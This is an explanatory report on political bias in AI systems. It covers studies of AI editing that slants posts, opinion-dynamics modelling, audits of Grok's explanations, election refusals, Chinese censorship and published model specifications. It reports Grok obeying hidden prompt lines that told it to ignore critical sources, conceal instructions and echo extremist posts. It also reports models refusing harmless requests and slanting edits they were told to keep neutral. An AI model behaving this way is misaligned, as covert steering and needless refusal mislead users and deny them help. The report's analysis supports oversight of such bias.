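A model's stated opinions don't reliably predict its edits either, so a questionnaire could fail to detect bias that affects people using a writing tool. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked each model for a statement on every topic and found that the opinions expressed correlated only moderately with the model's editing bias. On atheism, the models expressed positive opinions but tended to edit tweets in the opposite direction.

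Findings differ somewhat on how much AI editing changes what people say. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, studied over 880,000 texts and found that models made writing styles more alike but kept the core content. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that AI edits moved essays far from both the original drafts and the edits people would have made themselves. Both findings could be right, since a post can keep its main point but become more or less enthusiastic.

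The stance scores could also show bias where there is none, because polished AI prose might resemble one side's tweets more than the other's. To check the scores, the researchers told Gemma to support conservative or liberal views in varying strengths, and the scores moved as expected. This is good evidence that the scores respond to slant, but it doesn't prove that a score of zero is neutral. Human readers would be a better check, and Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest using them in future work.

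### From one post to a whole network

To study the effect on a whole network, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard set of equations for how people influence each other's opinions. Each person i starts with an opinion x_i(0) between 0 and 1. In every round, they combine that starting opinion with what they hear from others:

x_i(t+1) = λ_i · x_i(0) + (1 − λ_i) · Σ_j W_ij · y_j(t)

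Here λ_i is person i's stubbornness, the weight they keep on their starting opinion. W_ij is person j's share of the influence on person i, and these shares add to 1. y_j(t) is the opinion that j appears to hold in round t. Without AI, it is j's real opinion, x_j(t).

The AI's bias enters through y_j. In the simplest version, the AI pulls every opinion part of the way towards a fixed point ν ("nu"), which it treats as neutral:

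y = m · x + (1 − m) · ν

The closer m is to 1, the lighter the edit. With m = 0.9 and ν = 0.7, for example, a post at 0.30 moves to 0.34, one at 0.50 moves to 0.52, and a very supportive one at 0.90 drops to 0.88. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" who influences everybody in the network and whose own opinion never changes.

The researchers prove that opinions in this version always settle down, because each round shrinks the distance to the final state. To see how far the average moves, suppose that everyone is equally stubborn and has as much influence on others, in total, as others have on them. Let B be the average bias the AI would add if it edited everyone's starting opinion just once. Then

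shift in average opinion = B · (1 − λ) / (1 − m(1 − λ))

The shift is larger than B whenever m(1 − λ) > λ. The effect compounds because Ann's slanted post moves Ben's opinion a little, Ben's next post starts from his new opinion, and the AI slants that post too. Since m is below 1, the shift can exceed B only if λ is below one half, which means people give more weight to others than to their own starting views.

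### A simplified illustration

The arithmetic is easier if the AI adds the same bias b to everything people hear, whatever their opinions. This is an illustration, not a result from the study, though *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) adds a similar constant term to the same equations to describe groups of AI agents. If the average starts at s and settles at a, then a must satisfy

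a = λ · s + (1 − λ) · (a + b)

which gives

a = s + b(1 − λ)/λ

Suppose people keep a weight of λ = 0.2 on their starting views, and the AI adds b = 0.02 each round. The average view eventually shifts by 0.02 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 0.08, four times the bias. If the average starts at 0.50, it reaches 0.516 after one round, 0.529 after two and 0.571 after ten, and approaches 0.58.

A bias of 0.02 shifts opinion by 0.02 when stubbornness (λ) is 0.5, but by only 0.005 when λ is 0.8. So whether a society amplifies or dampens a small bias depends on how stubborn its members are, which the study did not measure.

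A shift of 0.08 also doesn't mean that 8 per cent of people change sides. If most people hold firm views well away from the middle, very few would cross it.

### Simulations on real networks

For a more realistic test, Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated opinions on real networks, including one of 81,306 Twitter users with about 1.8 million follower connections. They estimated the AI's effect from Gemma's actual edits and randomly chose some users to have all their posts edited by it. The average opinion started out against abortion and stayed that way when nobody used AI. As more users had Gemma edit their posts, the average moved in favour.

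When 60 per cent of users relied on Gemma, opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the average bias of a single round of edits. The shift was largest when the population was almost evenly split and the AI favoured the smaller side.

The amplification of 8.9 is the top of a range. In the simple formula, amplification cannot exceed (1 − λ)/λ, which is about 2.3 when stubbornness, λ, is at the researchers' usual setting of 0.3. Reaching 8.9 requires either much less stubborn people, with λ around 0.1, or features of the simulation that the formula leaves out, such as unequal influence and Gemma's uneven pull on different opinions. The ratio can also be large because the single-round bias is small, so a large ratio does not necessarily mean that opinion moved far.

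### Grok's explanations on X

AI can also slant what people read after a human has written it. X's "Explain this post" button gives users background from Grok on someone else's post. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated this feature with xAI's published instructions and a Grok 4.1 model that could search X and the web. They had Grok explain 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts five times each, in three bullet points, which produced 1,170 claims. GPT-5.4 then classified each claim as supporting abortion, opposing it or neutral.

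Grok's claims supported pro-choice posts 35 per cent of the time and contradicted them 10 per cent. Most of its claims about pro-life posts supported them, and 4 per cent contradicted them. After adjusting for repeated measurements, the researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one (95 per cent credible interval 9 to 38).

The researchers then removed the four guidelines in Grok's instructions one at a time. One calls for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", while remaining objective. ("Based" is internet slang for saying what one thinks regardless of who objects.) Including this guideline raised the gap in support by 20 points, and the bias that remained without it was not statistically significant. The other three had no significant effect on the gap, although the one calling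 for scientific evidence led to fewer neutral claims.

This is some of the clearest evidence on where a bias comes from, because the posts and the model stayed the same and only the instructions changed. It also shows that an instruction can produce a slant on a topic it doesn't mention. xAI had published the guideline, but few people would have guessed from reading it that it would favour one side on abortion. The experiment can't establish whether anybody at X or xAI expected it to.

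The audit covers only one topic and 78 posts from 2016, and an AI judge did the sorting. The researchers measured only which side the claims favoured. They didn't check whether the claims were true or changed anyone's mind.

Wachter and colleagues conclude that platforms can change such biases with "easy-to-implement" interventions. In support of this, Gemma's bias on abortion weakened and then reversed as its instructions became more conservative. But removing a bias may be harder than shifting it. All the editing models were told to preserve the user's meaning, and most still slanted the posts. To get neutral edits, a platform would have to measure the results and adjust its instructions for each topic.

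### How much of what people read has AI edited?

The simulations with the largest effects assume that an AI edits every post by 60 per cent of users. Actual use varies widely between platforms. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long form AI slop* gives figures for April to June 2026 from Pangram, a company that sells AI-detection software. Among posts of 50 to 250 words, Pangram classed 30 per cent on LinkedIn, 9 per cent on X and 3 per cent on Reddit as fully AI-generated. The shares were higher for longer posts, but Pangram classed 98 per cent of Reddit replies, where much of the arguing presumably happens, as human-written.

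Opinion shifts less when AI influences less of what people hear. In the illustration, if the AI adds its bias of 0.02 to only 9 per cent of what people hear, the average bias is 0.0018 and opinion moves by about 0.007 instead of 0.08. At LinkedIn's 30 per cent, opinion moves by 0.024.

Pangram's figures are only a rough guide to how much AI influences what people post. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X are flooded with AI spam, browsing data suggests* explains that the data come from people who installed Pangram's browser extension and agreed to share their data. The figures also leave out human drafts improved by AI, which Tsirtsis and colleagues studied.

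Estimates for the wider web differ too. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found significant signs of AI authorship on 10 per cent of English-language pages collected in July 2026, and on over a third of those published since ChatGPT came out. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), which corrects for detection errors, puts the overall share at about 25 per cent in August. Both studies found that the share of AI-written content was growing.

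Readers may also see more AI text than these shares suggest. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) analysed 995,629 LinkedIn posts and linked AI writing to higher engagement, and many feeds show posts with higher engagement more prominently. This is a correlation, and people who use AI may be better at attracting attention.

Platforms can also scale back built-in editing. LinkedIn's tool for improving posts was a leading example of such editing when Tsirtsis and colleagues began their work. In July 2026, LinkedIn said it was replacing the tool with one that proofreads posts without changing the user's voice (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*). Users can still paste a draft into any chatbot.

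### Do the other assumptions hold?

The illustration is probably too pessimistic because it assumes a constant bias. In Tsirtsis and colleagues' equations, the AI's pull weakens as opinion approaches the AI's neutral point. With λ = 0.2, m = 0.9 and ν = 0.7, the AI still initially adds 0.02 to an average opinion of 0.50, but the final shift is 0.057 instead of 0.08.

Companies also replace their models, and GPT-5.6 Luna reversed far fewer posts than Gemma did on most topics. A personalised model might not pull everyone in one direction. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models an AI that follows each user's past values, which would keep people close to their old opinions.

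People might also discount posts that sound like AI. More than a million people have clicked LinkedIn's button for reporting "AI slop" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button*). If readers ignored half the slant in everything they read, the shift in the illustration would fall by half, to 0.04. But they can do this only if they notice the AI, and they have little reason to suspect it in a friend's post that AI has lightly edited. Gallegos and colleagues found that a message may persuade readers just as much when they know AI wrote it.

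Tsirtsis and colleagues relaxed two other assumptions, letting people become less stubborn when others disagreed with them and less likely to use AI as their own opinions grew stronger. Surprisingly, the average opinion moved further in the AI's direction when people with strong opinions cut back on AI more sharply.

The biggest uncertainty is whether people on social media behave as the equations predict. *Cascade-driven opinion dynamics on social networks* (2025) notes that researchers have validated the Friedkin–Johnsen model offline, where people discuss a subject directly. Someone scrolling through a feed may barely register most posts and may react against others. A round in the model also has no fixed length, so ten rounds could mean ten days or ten years.

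The nearest real-world evidence weighs against steady accumulation, because eight weeks of hidden chatbot arguments had no growing effect on users. But that experiment didn't involve people influencing each other, which is the source of the amplification in the equations. Tsirtsis and colleagues accept that only a large study on a real platform could confirm the effect.

### Rival models with opposite leans

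If half of what people hear comes through a model that adds 0.02 and half through one that subtracts 0.02, the average bias is zero and average opinion does not change. If the split is 75 to 25, the average bias is 0.01, and average opinion in the illustration shifts by 0.04. Each model's effect depends on its share of the conversation multiplied by its bias, so a small rival would need a strong opposite bias to balance a popular model.

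The editing models mostly moved posts about abortion towards supporting it, while Grok's explanations on X favoured the pro-life side. Someone who uses Grok to explain a post that Gemma has edited could therefore encounter both biases, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly. Most of the models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested leaned the same way on most topics, so switching from one mainstream model to another would often not change the direction of the slant.

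Models with opposite biases can also push groups apart without changing the average opinion. Suppose two equally large groups both start at 0.50 and each uses a different model. If members hear only from their own group, with the same λ of 0.2 and biases of plus and minus 0.02, one group ends up at 0.58 and the other at 0.42. A national poll would show no change in the average, despite a gap of 0.16. If a tenth of what each group hears comes from the other group, slanted by that group's model, the gap shrinks to about 0.07. Competition between models would therefore protect people mainly to the extent that they hear from the other group.

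## When do refusals, omissions and hidden instructions steer users?

A model can influence opinion through what it leaves out as well as what it writes. If it follows a hidden instruction to ignore certain sources, its answer still looks complete, so the user has less reason to look elsewhere than after a refusal, which shows that something is missing.

### Telling one refusal from another

AI companies have good reasons for some refusals. A recipe for a nerve agent is dangerous whoever asks for it. Other answers would break the law, as Holocaust denial does in Germany. Election details are a milder case, but polling places and candidate lists can change at short notice, and an out-of-date answer can cause someone to miss their chance to vote.

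If a model refuses a request because of danger or outdated facts, it should also refuse the same request about the other side, since neither reason depends on which side the request favours. A paired-prompt test can check this. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, recall that in 2023 users found that ChatGPT wrote poems praising Joe Biden but refused to write them for Donald Trump. Neither poem is dangerous or illegal. OpenAI might have thought that praise for Trump would offend more people, but that would itself have been a political judgement.

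A single pair of requests proves little, because a model may refuse one and not the other by chance. If a model refuses 10 per cent of requests for political poems at random, whoever the poem is about, it will refuse exactly one of the two poems in 18 per cent of pairs (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). Testers therefore need to repeat each request many times.

The law is a less reliable justification for refusing than danger, because a law can be partisan. A company that obeys a ban on criticising the government has a legal reason to refuse, but its refusals still favour the government.

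### Election questions

AI companies handle election questions inconsistently. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported on 10 September that Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were opening up to questions about the American midterms. It also reported that a new study had found nearly a third of their answers about voting incomplete or outdated. On the same day, Jornal Já's *Eleições 2026* (2026) reported from Brazil that Google had put a "preventive block" on Gemini's answers about elections, candidates and voting dates. Google described this as a global measure against outdated or false information. The two reports conflict unless Google's block varies by country or type of question.

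Caution can leave voters with less information. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found no factual errors in 402 answers from ChatGPT and Google's search AI in early 2026, compared with error rates of 7 to 8 per cent a few months earlier. But around 2 February, partway through the test, Google's AI began answering many election questions with only a list of links. The average length of the text fell from 225 words to nine, and the share of answers that mentioned the state's official election website fell from 56 per cent to zero. In spot checks, Google's AI still wrote summaries for questions on other subjects.

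There is no evidence that this change hurt one party's voters more than the other's, so it looks unhelpful rather than political. All 79 answers to an account with a history of election-sceptic browsing were links only, but the researchers collected them all after the switch, so they aren't evidence that Google singled out sceptics. Mentioning the state's election website is a better precaution, because it protects voters from outdated facts and still helps them. ChatGPT did this in 88 per cent of its answers when asked for the nearest polling place.

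Refusing to recommend a candidate is easier to defend, provided the model refuses for every party. Brookings found that Gemini refused every question on two political quizzes, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than the version before it. When asked on one quiz to rate each party from 0 to 100, every chatbot except Gab's Arya either declined or gave both parties 50. Arya gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70. Chatbots don't always refuse to recommend candidates, though. The day before the midterms, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported that chatbots were recommending them.

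### Who won the 2020 election?

On 27 October 2026, a week before the midterms, a user of the social network Bluesky posted a screenshot of AI Mode, the chatbot in Google's search engine, declining to say who had won the 2020 presidential election. The next day, Molloy asked AI Mode matched questions about the 2016 and 2020 elections, as described in *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* (2026). AI Mode confirmed that Trump had won in 2016 and that Hillary Clinton had not. When asked whether Biden had won in 2020, and then whether Trump had, it only suggested looking the answer up.

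AI Mode declined the questions about both 2020 candidates, so a test that compared them would have found equal treatment. But declining treats a settled result as open, which helps the only side that disputes it. Comparing 2020 with 2016 reveals the problem, so testers have to think about which requests match.

Google told the technology site Ars Technica that AI Mode checks election answers against news coverage or Associated Press results for recent races, and against historical records for older ones. The company said there had been "a technical gap with 2020" and that Senate races from 2022 had the same problem. That explanation fits another screenshot from the same user, in which AI Mode didn't answer a question about whether Senator Lisa Murkowski, who last ran in 2022, was up for re-election. Someone writing a rule to please Trump would have had little reason to cover Senate races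 in general.

Google didn't explain why AI Mode named Biden for people searching from other countries. One guess is that the check runs only for American users. *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will* (Katz, 2026) found that the Gemini app also named Biden. Molloy lists several reasons for suspicion, including Google's $1 million gift to Trump's inauguration, but still thinks the company's account may be true. AI Mode was naming Biden again by the evening of 28 October. An error is the most likely explanation, though nobody outside Google can confirm it.

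The evidence is thinner for America.gov, a government chatbot that the Trump administration launched in September 2026 and that runs on Grok and Gemini. In *Google AI Search Refuses To Say Who Won The 2020 Election*, Bode (2026), a fierce critic of the administration, accuses the chatbot of spreading partisan propaganda. Bode says it struggles to describe the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol correctly but does name Biden as the winner in 2020. A political instruction could produce these mixed results, but so could poor sources or differences between the two models.

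### Models built under Chinese censorship

The Chinese government openly restricts what AI companies' models can write. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". They forbid output that incites subversion of state power, damages the country's image or undermines national unity.

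A technical standard from 2024 turns these rules into tests. A company must keep a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model has to refuse at least 95 per cent of those it is tested on. The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of these. So a company can't comply by having its model refuse every political question, because the model has to give acceptable answers to some of them.

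Lim and Röttger tested whether such pressures affect what models write. They took 60 political issues from American and Chinese news, half about each country, and gave each of four models 36,000 writing requests about them in English and Chinese. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the texts by stance. The table gives the results for the issues about China.

| Model | Only supportive, in English | Only supportive, in Chinese | Refused, in English | Refused, in Chinese |
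|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 6.0% | 22.1% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.3 (US) | 7.0% | 16.7% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | 10.9% | 30.2% | 0.5% | 3.7% |
| Qwen 3 (China) | 6.3% | 29.5% | 1.7% | 5.3% |

Unlike the American models, the two Chinese models refused more often in Chinese than in English. But one-sided support was far more common than refusal. In Chinese, DeepSeek wrote about eight purely supportive texts for every request it refused. An audit that counted only refusals would miss most of the slant. Users would miss it too, because a favourable essay about Xi Jinping's style of government looks like any other essay.

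The American models also became much more supportive when asked in Chinese, so censorship rules for Chinese companies can't be the whole explanation. The American models probably learned this from Chinese text, some of which Waight and colleagues found comes from the state-controlled press. Overall, the language of the request had a somewhat larger effect than the model's country of origin.

The issues about the United States separate the two influences better. When the language changed from English to Chinese, the share of mostly or wholly critical texts rose from 19 to 30 per cent for both Chinese models but fell slightly for the American models. Exposure to Chinese text alone would presumably have shifted all four models in the same direction. Still, Lim and Röttger call their findings on country of origin descriptive, because they could not separate deliberate training from differences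 in the data.

Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025), in *Do language models favor their home countries?*, asked four models to rate world leaders and countries from 1 to 5. DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than GPT-4o, Grok or Mistral did, especially in the simplified Chinese script used on the mainland. But it consistently rated the French president, Emmanuel Macron, above Xi, scored Xi slightly below neutral on human rights, and rated Taiwan and Japan highest of the places surveyed. The French model, Mistral, didn't favour Macron more than the other models did. These results don't fit a simple rule that models favour their home country.

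DeepSeek also produces reasoning text before its answer, and Chang and colleagues read it for signs of instructions. When they asked for a rating of Xi, the reasoning included the phrases "a highly sensitive topic" and "avoiding commentary on domestic policies". The answer then read, "We resolutely support President Xi Jinping's leadership". Chang and colleagues conclude that the reasoning reveals an explicit directive. This is plausible given the Chinese rules, but reasoning text is model output, and a model trained on cautious examples could write such sentences without any current instruction. The passage is strong evidence that DeepSeek has learned to avoid the subject, but weaker evidence about how it learned to do so.

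Changes in a model's answers over time can be more revealing. According to Lim and Röttger, DeepSeek at first answered candidly about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, which the Chinese army crushed, and later refused to answer, though the historical evidence hadn't changed.

### Gemini's images of people

In February 2024 Google added a tool for generating pictures of people to its Gemini app. Users soon shared historically inaccurate images of Nazis, American Founding Fathers and nineteenth-century senators, and many conservatives saw them as proof of a "woke" agenda.

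Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people when a user asked for, say, football players without giving further details about them. This tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan wrote that a user who asks for a Black teacher or a white veterinarian should get one, and that Google hadn't wanted the tool to refuse images of any group.

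Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people while it worked on a fix. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a memo seen by NPR (2024) that some responses had "shown bias". He promised new product guidelines, a better launch process and more testing.

The default was a deliberate value judgement, and Google defended it publicly even while apologising. A varied group of football players is a reasonable response when the user hasn't specified who should appear. The mistake was applying the default when the user or the historical record had already specified this. There is no sign that anyone at Google wanted to mislead people about history, and a false picture of a Founding Father is much easier to spot than a slanted paragraph.

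### Grok's instruction to ignore critical sources

A year later, users of X noticed a new line in Grok's system prompt: "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." They could find it because xAI didn't stop people from reading the prompt. Grok had previously named both men when asked who spread misinformation.

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change. He said an employee had made it without asking anyone, thinking it would help (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and that Musk wasn't involved. xAI removed the line as soon as users pointed it out, and Babuschkin said the episode showed that open prompts worked.

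That is partly fair, since secrecy would have made the line much harder to find. But in April tests, Grok still didn't repeat its old criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said it had not changed the prompt again. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that xAI may have used other methods, such as further training. When someone asked for openness about those methods too, Babuschkin replied, "Good point". An ordinary model update could also explain the softer answers, so the suggestion remains unproven.

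### The "white genocide" replies

On 14 May 2025, Grok began replying to unrelated posts on X with talk of a "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory. One user had asked about a picture of a dog, another about a baseball player. When some users pointed out that the answer was off topic, Grok apologised and then returned to the subject. Aric Toler, a reporter at *The New York Times*, was the first to document the pattern.

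A Grok reply to one user included the claim that its "creators at xAI" had instructed it to address the topic, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily. Such accounts are poor evidence because they may be invented, but xAI then largely confirmed this one. The company said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI admitted its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented". xAI restored the old prompt and promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, tighten its reviews and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

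The next day Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests that the modified prompt also included an instruction to distrust "mainstream narratives", and that Grok applied it to a subject the prompt's author didn't have in mind. xAI didn't say whether the two were connected.

### July 2025: politically incorrect by instruction

In June, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to change it. On 6 July xAI added lines to Grok's published prompt. *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*, a report from The Verge, quotes an instruction to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", followed by "No need to repeat this to the user." Another instruction was not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were "well substantiated". Two days later Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called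 itself "MechaHitler".

xAI removed the published line about politically incorrect claims that same day, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). The company later blamed old instructions that an update late on 7 July had accidentally restored, and which stayed active for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI said it had experimented with the wording to find the harmful lines. One told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and keep the reply engaging. xAI said that together these lines led Grok to echo extremist posts in the same thread. The company deleted the old code, rebuilt the system and published the new prompt.

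This account is believable, because an instruction to match a user's tone would make a model repeat hateful threads. Patrick Hall of George Washington University also told NPR that models don't precisely understand their system prompts, so unintended effects are likely. However, outsiders couldn't repeat xAI's experiments. Two months after xAI promised to publish all its prompts, the programmer Willison (2025) noticed that the line about offending people didn't appear in the history of the published prompts.

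The antisemitic posts overshadowed a more ordinary political shift in Grok's answers. *The New York Times* asked Grok 41 political questions from a University of Chicago research centre, using the prompts xAI had used at different times. Between May and 11 July, more than half the answers moved right, mainly on government and the economy. About a third moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

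One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the May prompt, Grok said it couldn't answer without neutral statistics. With the July prompt, it said the left had been associated with more violent incidents. A version of Grok sold to businesses without these instructions gave more neutral answers to the same 41 questions, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right*. That points to the prompt as the cause, as did the later experiment on Grok's abortion explanations.

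Also in July, users found that the newly released Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own. xAI said it had not instructed the model to do this, which suggests that an owner's opinions can reach users without a hidden instruction. When a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that xAI had made it, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said. xAI added an instruction to rely on "independent analysis" and, as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports, promised to fix the underlying model as well.

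### Which cases were steering?

The table applies the six tests for a default to each case. "Unclear" means that the public evidence doesn't settle the point.

| Case | Intention | Disclosure | Override | Equal treatment | Evidence | Would users object? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese political controls | Fails | In part: the rules are public | Fails where the model refuses | Fails | Fails on censored events | Many would | Steering, though its share of the slant is disputed |
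| Gemini's images | Passes | Fails | Fails for some requests | Unclear | Fails | Many did | Error |
| Grok: ignored sources | Fails | In part: users could read the prompt | Unclear | Fails | Fails | Most would | Steering |
| Grok: "white genocide" | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Most would | Steering |
| Grok: antisemitic posts | Passes, but careless | Fails | Unclear | Fails | Fails | Most would | Error |
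| Grok: July shift to the right | Fails | In part: xAI published some lines | Unclear | Unclear | Fails on at least one question | Depends partly on their politics | Disputed, probably steering |
| Grok 4: Musk's opinions | Passes, by xAI's account | Fails | Unclear | Fails | Fails | Most would | Error |
| Google AI Mode: 2020 result | Unclear | Fails | Unclear | Fails against 2016 | Fails | Many would | Probably error |

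xAI blamed the first two Grok incidents on changes that nobody had approved. Even if that is true, they were still steering, because somebody with access to the prompt wrote an instruction to change what Grok told the public about a political matter. It does affect who deserves the blame. The company reversed both changes quickly, but the second one got past its reviewers three months after the first had shown that one employee could rewrite the prompt alone.

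People still dispute whether anyone senior wanted either change. Musk himself had promoted the claim about South Africa, and the first instruction protected him. But Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* points out that Grok has often contradicted Musk on immigration and transgender issues, which an owner with complete control would presumably have prevented.

The shift to the right in July is the hardest case to classify. xAI could reply that Grok had leaned left, that Musk had openly said he would change it, and that the new instructions were public on GitHub. A company is entitled to correct a lean, but it should aim for balance and measure the result. xAI instead told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased before it had looked at any. Grok's answer on political violence went from a refusal to a verdict against the left because xAI had changed the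 prompt, not because the evidence had changed. Someone reading Grok's reply under a post on X also had no reason to look for its instructions on GitHub.

The same objection applies to the Chinese rules. The Chinese government publishes them, and a user in China may well know that a chatbot won't criticise the government. But a student in another country who asks DeepSeek for an essay on Tibet may never have heard of the rules, and the essay won't mention them.

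## What do published model specifications promise?

xAI blamed two of Grok's slanted instructions on changes that nobody had approved. An excuse like that is easier to judge if the company has already written down how its model should handle politics. OpenAI has done this in its Model Spec since May 2024, and Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026. Both are model specifications, documents in which an AI company states how its models are meant to behave.

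A published specification helps people tell whether a model's behaviour is a mistake or the company's choice. If a model declines to write a speech against rent control, they can look up whether the company wanted it to. The AI commentator Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, adds that a company takes responsibility for a behaviour by writing it down. He thinks this is valuable even when the specification is bad.

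### From changing minds to having an agenda

OpenAI's first Model Spec had a rule headed "Don't try to change anyone's mind", under which the model should inform people without trying to influence them. In one example, a user insists that the Earth is flat. The preferred answer was that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that the model wasn't there to persuade anyone, though OpenAI said it was unsure about this.

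That rule wrongly focused on whether a model changes people's minds. Accurate facts often do, so a model that took the rule seriously might withhold them. A model could also give slanted answers without breaking the rule, as long as it only repeated what the user already believed.

OpenAI rewrote the Spec in February 2025. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the new version aimed to help people make their own decisions, partly by "avoiding steering users with an agenda". The rule headed "Don't have an agenda" lists several kinds of steering: psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts, selectively stressing or omitting viewpoints, and refusing to engage with controversial topics. So OpenAI accepts that a model can steer people without saying anything false, as the two summaries of the train drivers' strike would.

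Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* quotes the line "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda". The line makes more sense as a warning against treating refusal as automatically neutral, because it goes too far if taken literally. The ChatGPT app declined to say whom to vote for when Convovo asked, and a refusal that covers every candidate doesn't obviously serve anybody's agenda.

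The rule applies only when the model steers people in pursuit of an agenda, so it doesn't cover a lean that comes from ordinary web text. Under a separate default, which dates from the first Spec, the model should take an objective point of view. In the 2025 text, this includes describing the significant positions on a disputed question fairly, so a lopsided answer falls short whatever caused it.

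Under the 2025 text, the model can be objective and still take some moral positions. On most ethical questions, it should explain the relevant laws, norms and cultural views without taking a stance, except when the question involves violations of fundamental human rights. If a user asks whether slavery and genocide are bad, for example, the model should simply say yes.

Few people would want a balanced answer to that question. But the phrase "human rights" doesn't make clear how far the exception extends, because both sides of many disputes appeal to human rights. In the abortion debate, one side invokes a right to life and the other a right to control one's own body, and OpenAI evidently doesn't intend the exception to settle that debate.

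### Who can switch objectivity off?

In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) gives politics as one reason for having defaults. A model that discusses politics has to balance staying neutral with helping people explore ideas freely, and OpenAI thinks it impractical for the model to work out that balance in every conversation. The company therefore sets a default that people can change.

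OpenAI's "chain of command" determines who can change a default. It assigns every instruction one of five levels of authority, and when instructions conflict, the one with the higher level takes precedence. OpenAI uses "system message" only for its own hidden instructions and "developer message" for an operator's instructions.

| Level | Where its instructions come from | Who can override a rule that the Spec puts at this level |
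|---|---|---|
| Root | The Spec alone | Nobody, in any conversation |
| System | The Spec or OpenAI's system messages | OpenAI, with a system message |
| Developer | The operator, plus some defaults in the Spec | The operator, explicitly |
| User | The user, plus some defaults in the Spec | The user or the operator, explicitly |
| Guideline | The Spec | Anyone, even by implication |

The difference between the last two levels, user and guideline, matters most for politics. Avoiding swear words is a guideline, so a user can override it implicitly by asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate. Objectivity is a user-level default, which takes an explicit request to override, such as asking for a speech against rent control. A model shouldn't drop it just because the user sounds like a landlord. OpenAI explains that defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity "shouldn't quietly drift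 based on vibes", and that an explicit request keeps the change visible.

This rule works well for the person who makes the request, but less well for customers when an operator makes the request on their behalf, because they may never see it. OpenAI acknowledges that users may be unaware of developer and system messages, and that an operator's goals may not match theirs. Even operators may not know what OpenAI's inserted system messages contain.

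*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* criticised the February 2025 version because whoever controlled the top level could change all the other rules. OpenAI has since partly addressed this. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the top level and the system level had equal authority until September 2025, when OpenAI put the top level, now called Root, above the system level. A hidden system message can therefore no longer override a root rule. But OpenAI still writes the root rules, and the objectivity rule isn't one of them, so a system message can still override it.

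### The promise about ChatGPT

The ranking doesn't stop OpenAI from slanting ChatGPT, but the company promises to "never use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity" in ChatGPT and its other consumer products. OpenAI calls this commitment one of its red-line principles. The October 2025 text has a broader version, under which customisation, personalisation and localisation must never override anything above the guideline level, which includes objectivity.

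xAI's instruction to ignore sources critical of Elon Musk and Donald Trump would clearly have broken such a promise. It was a hidden instruction in a consumer product, and it told the model which evidence to leave out.

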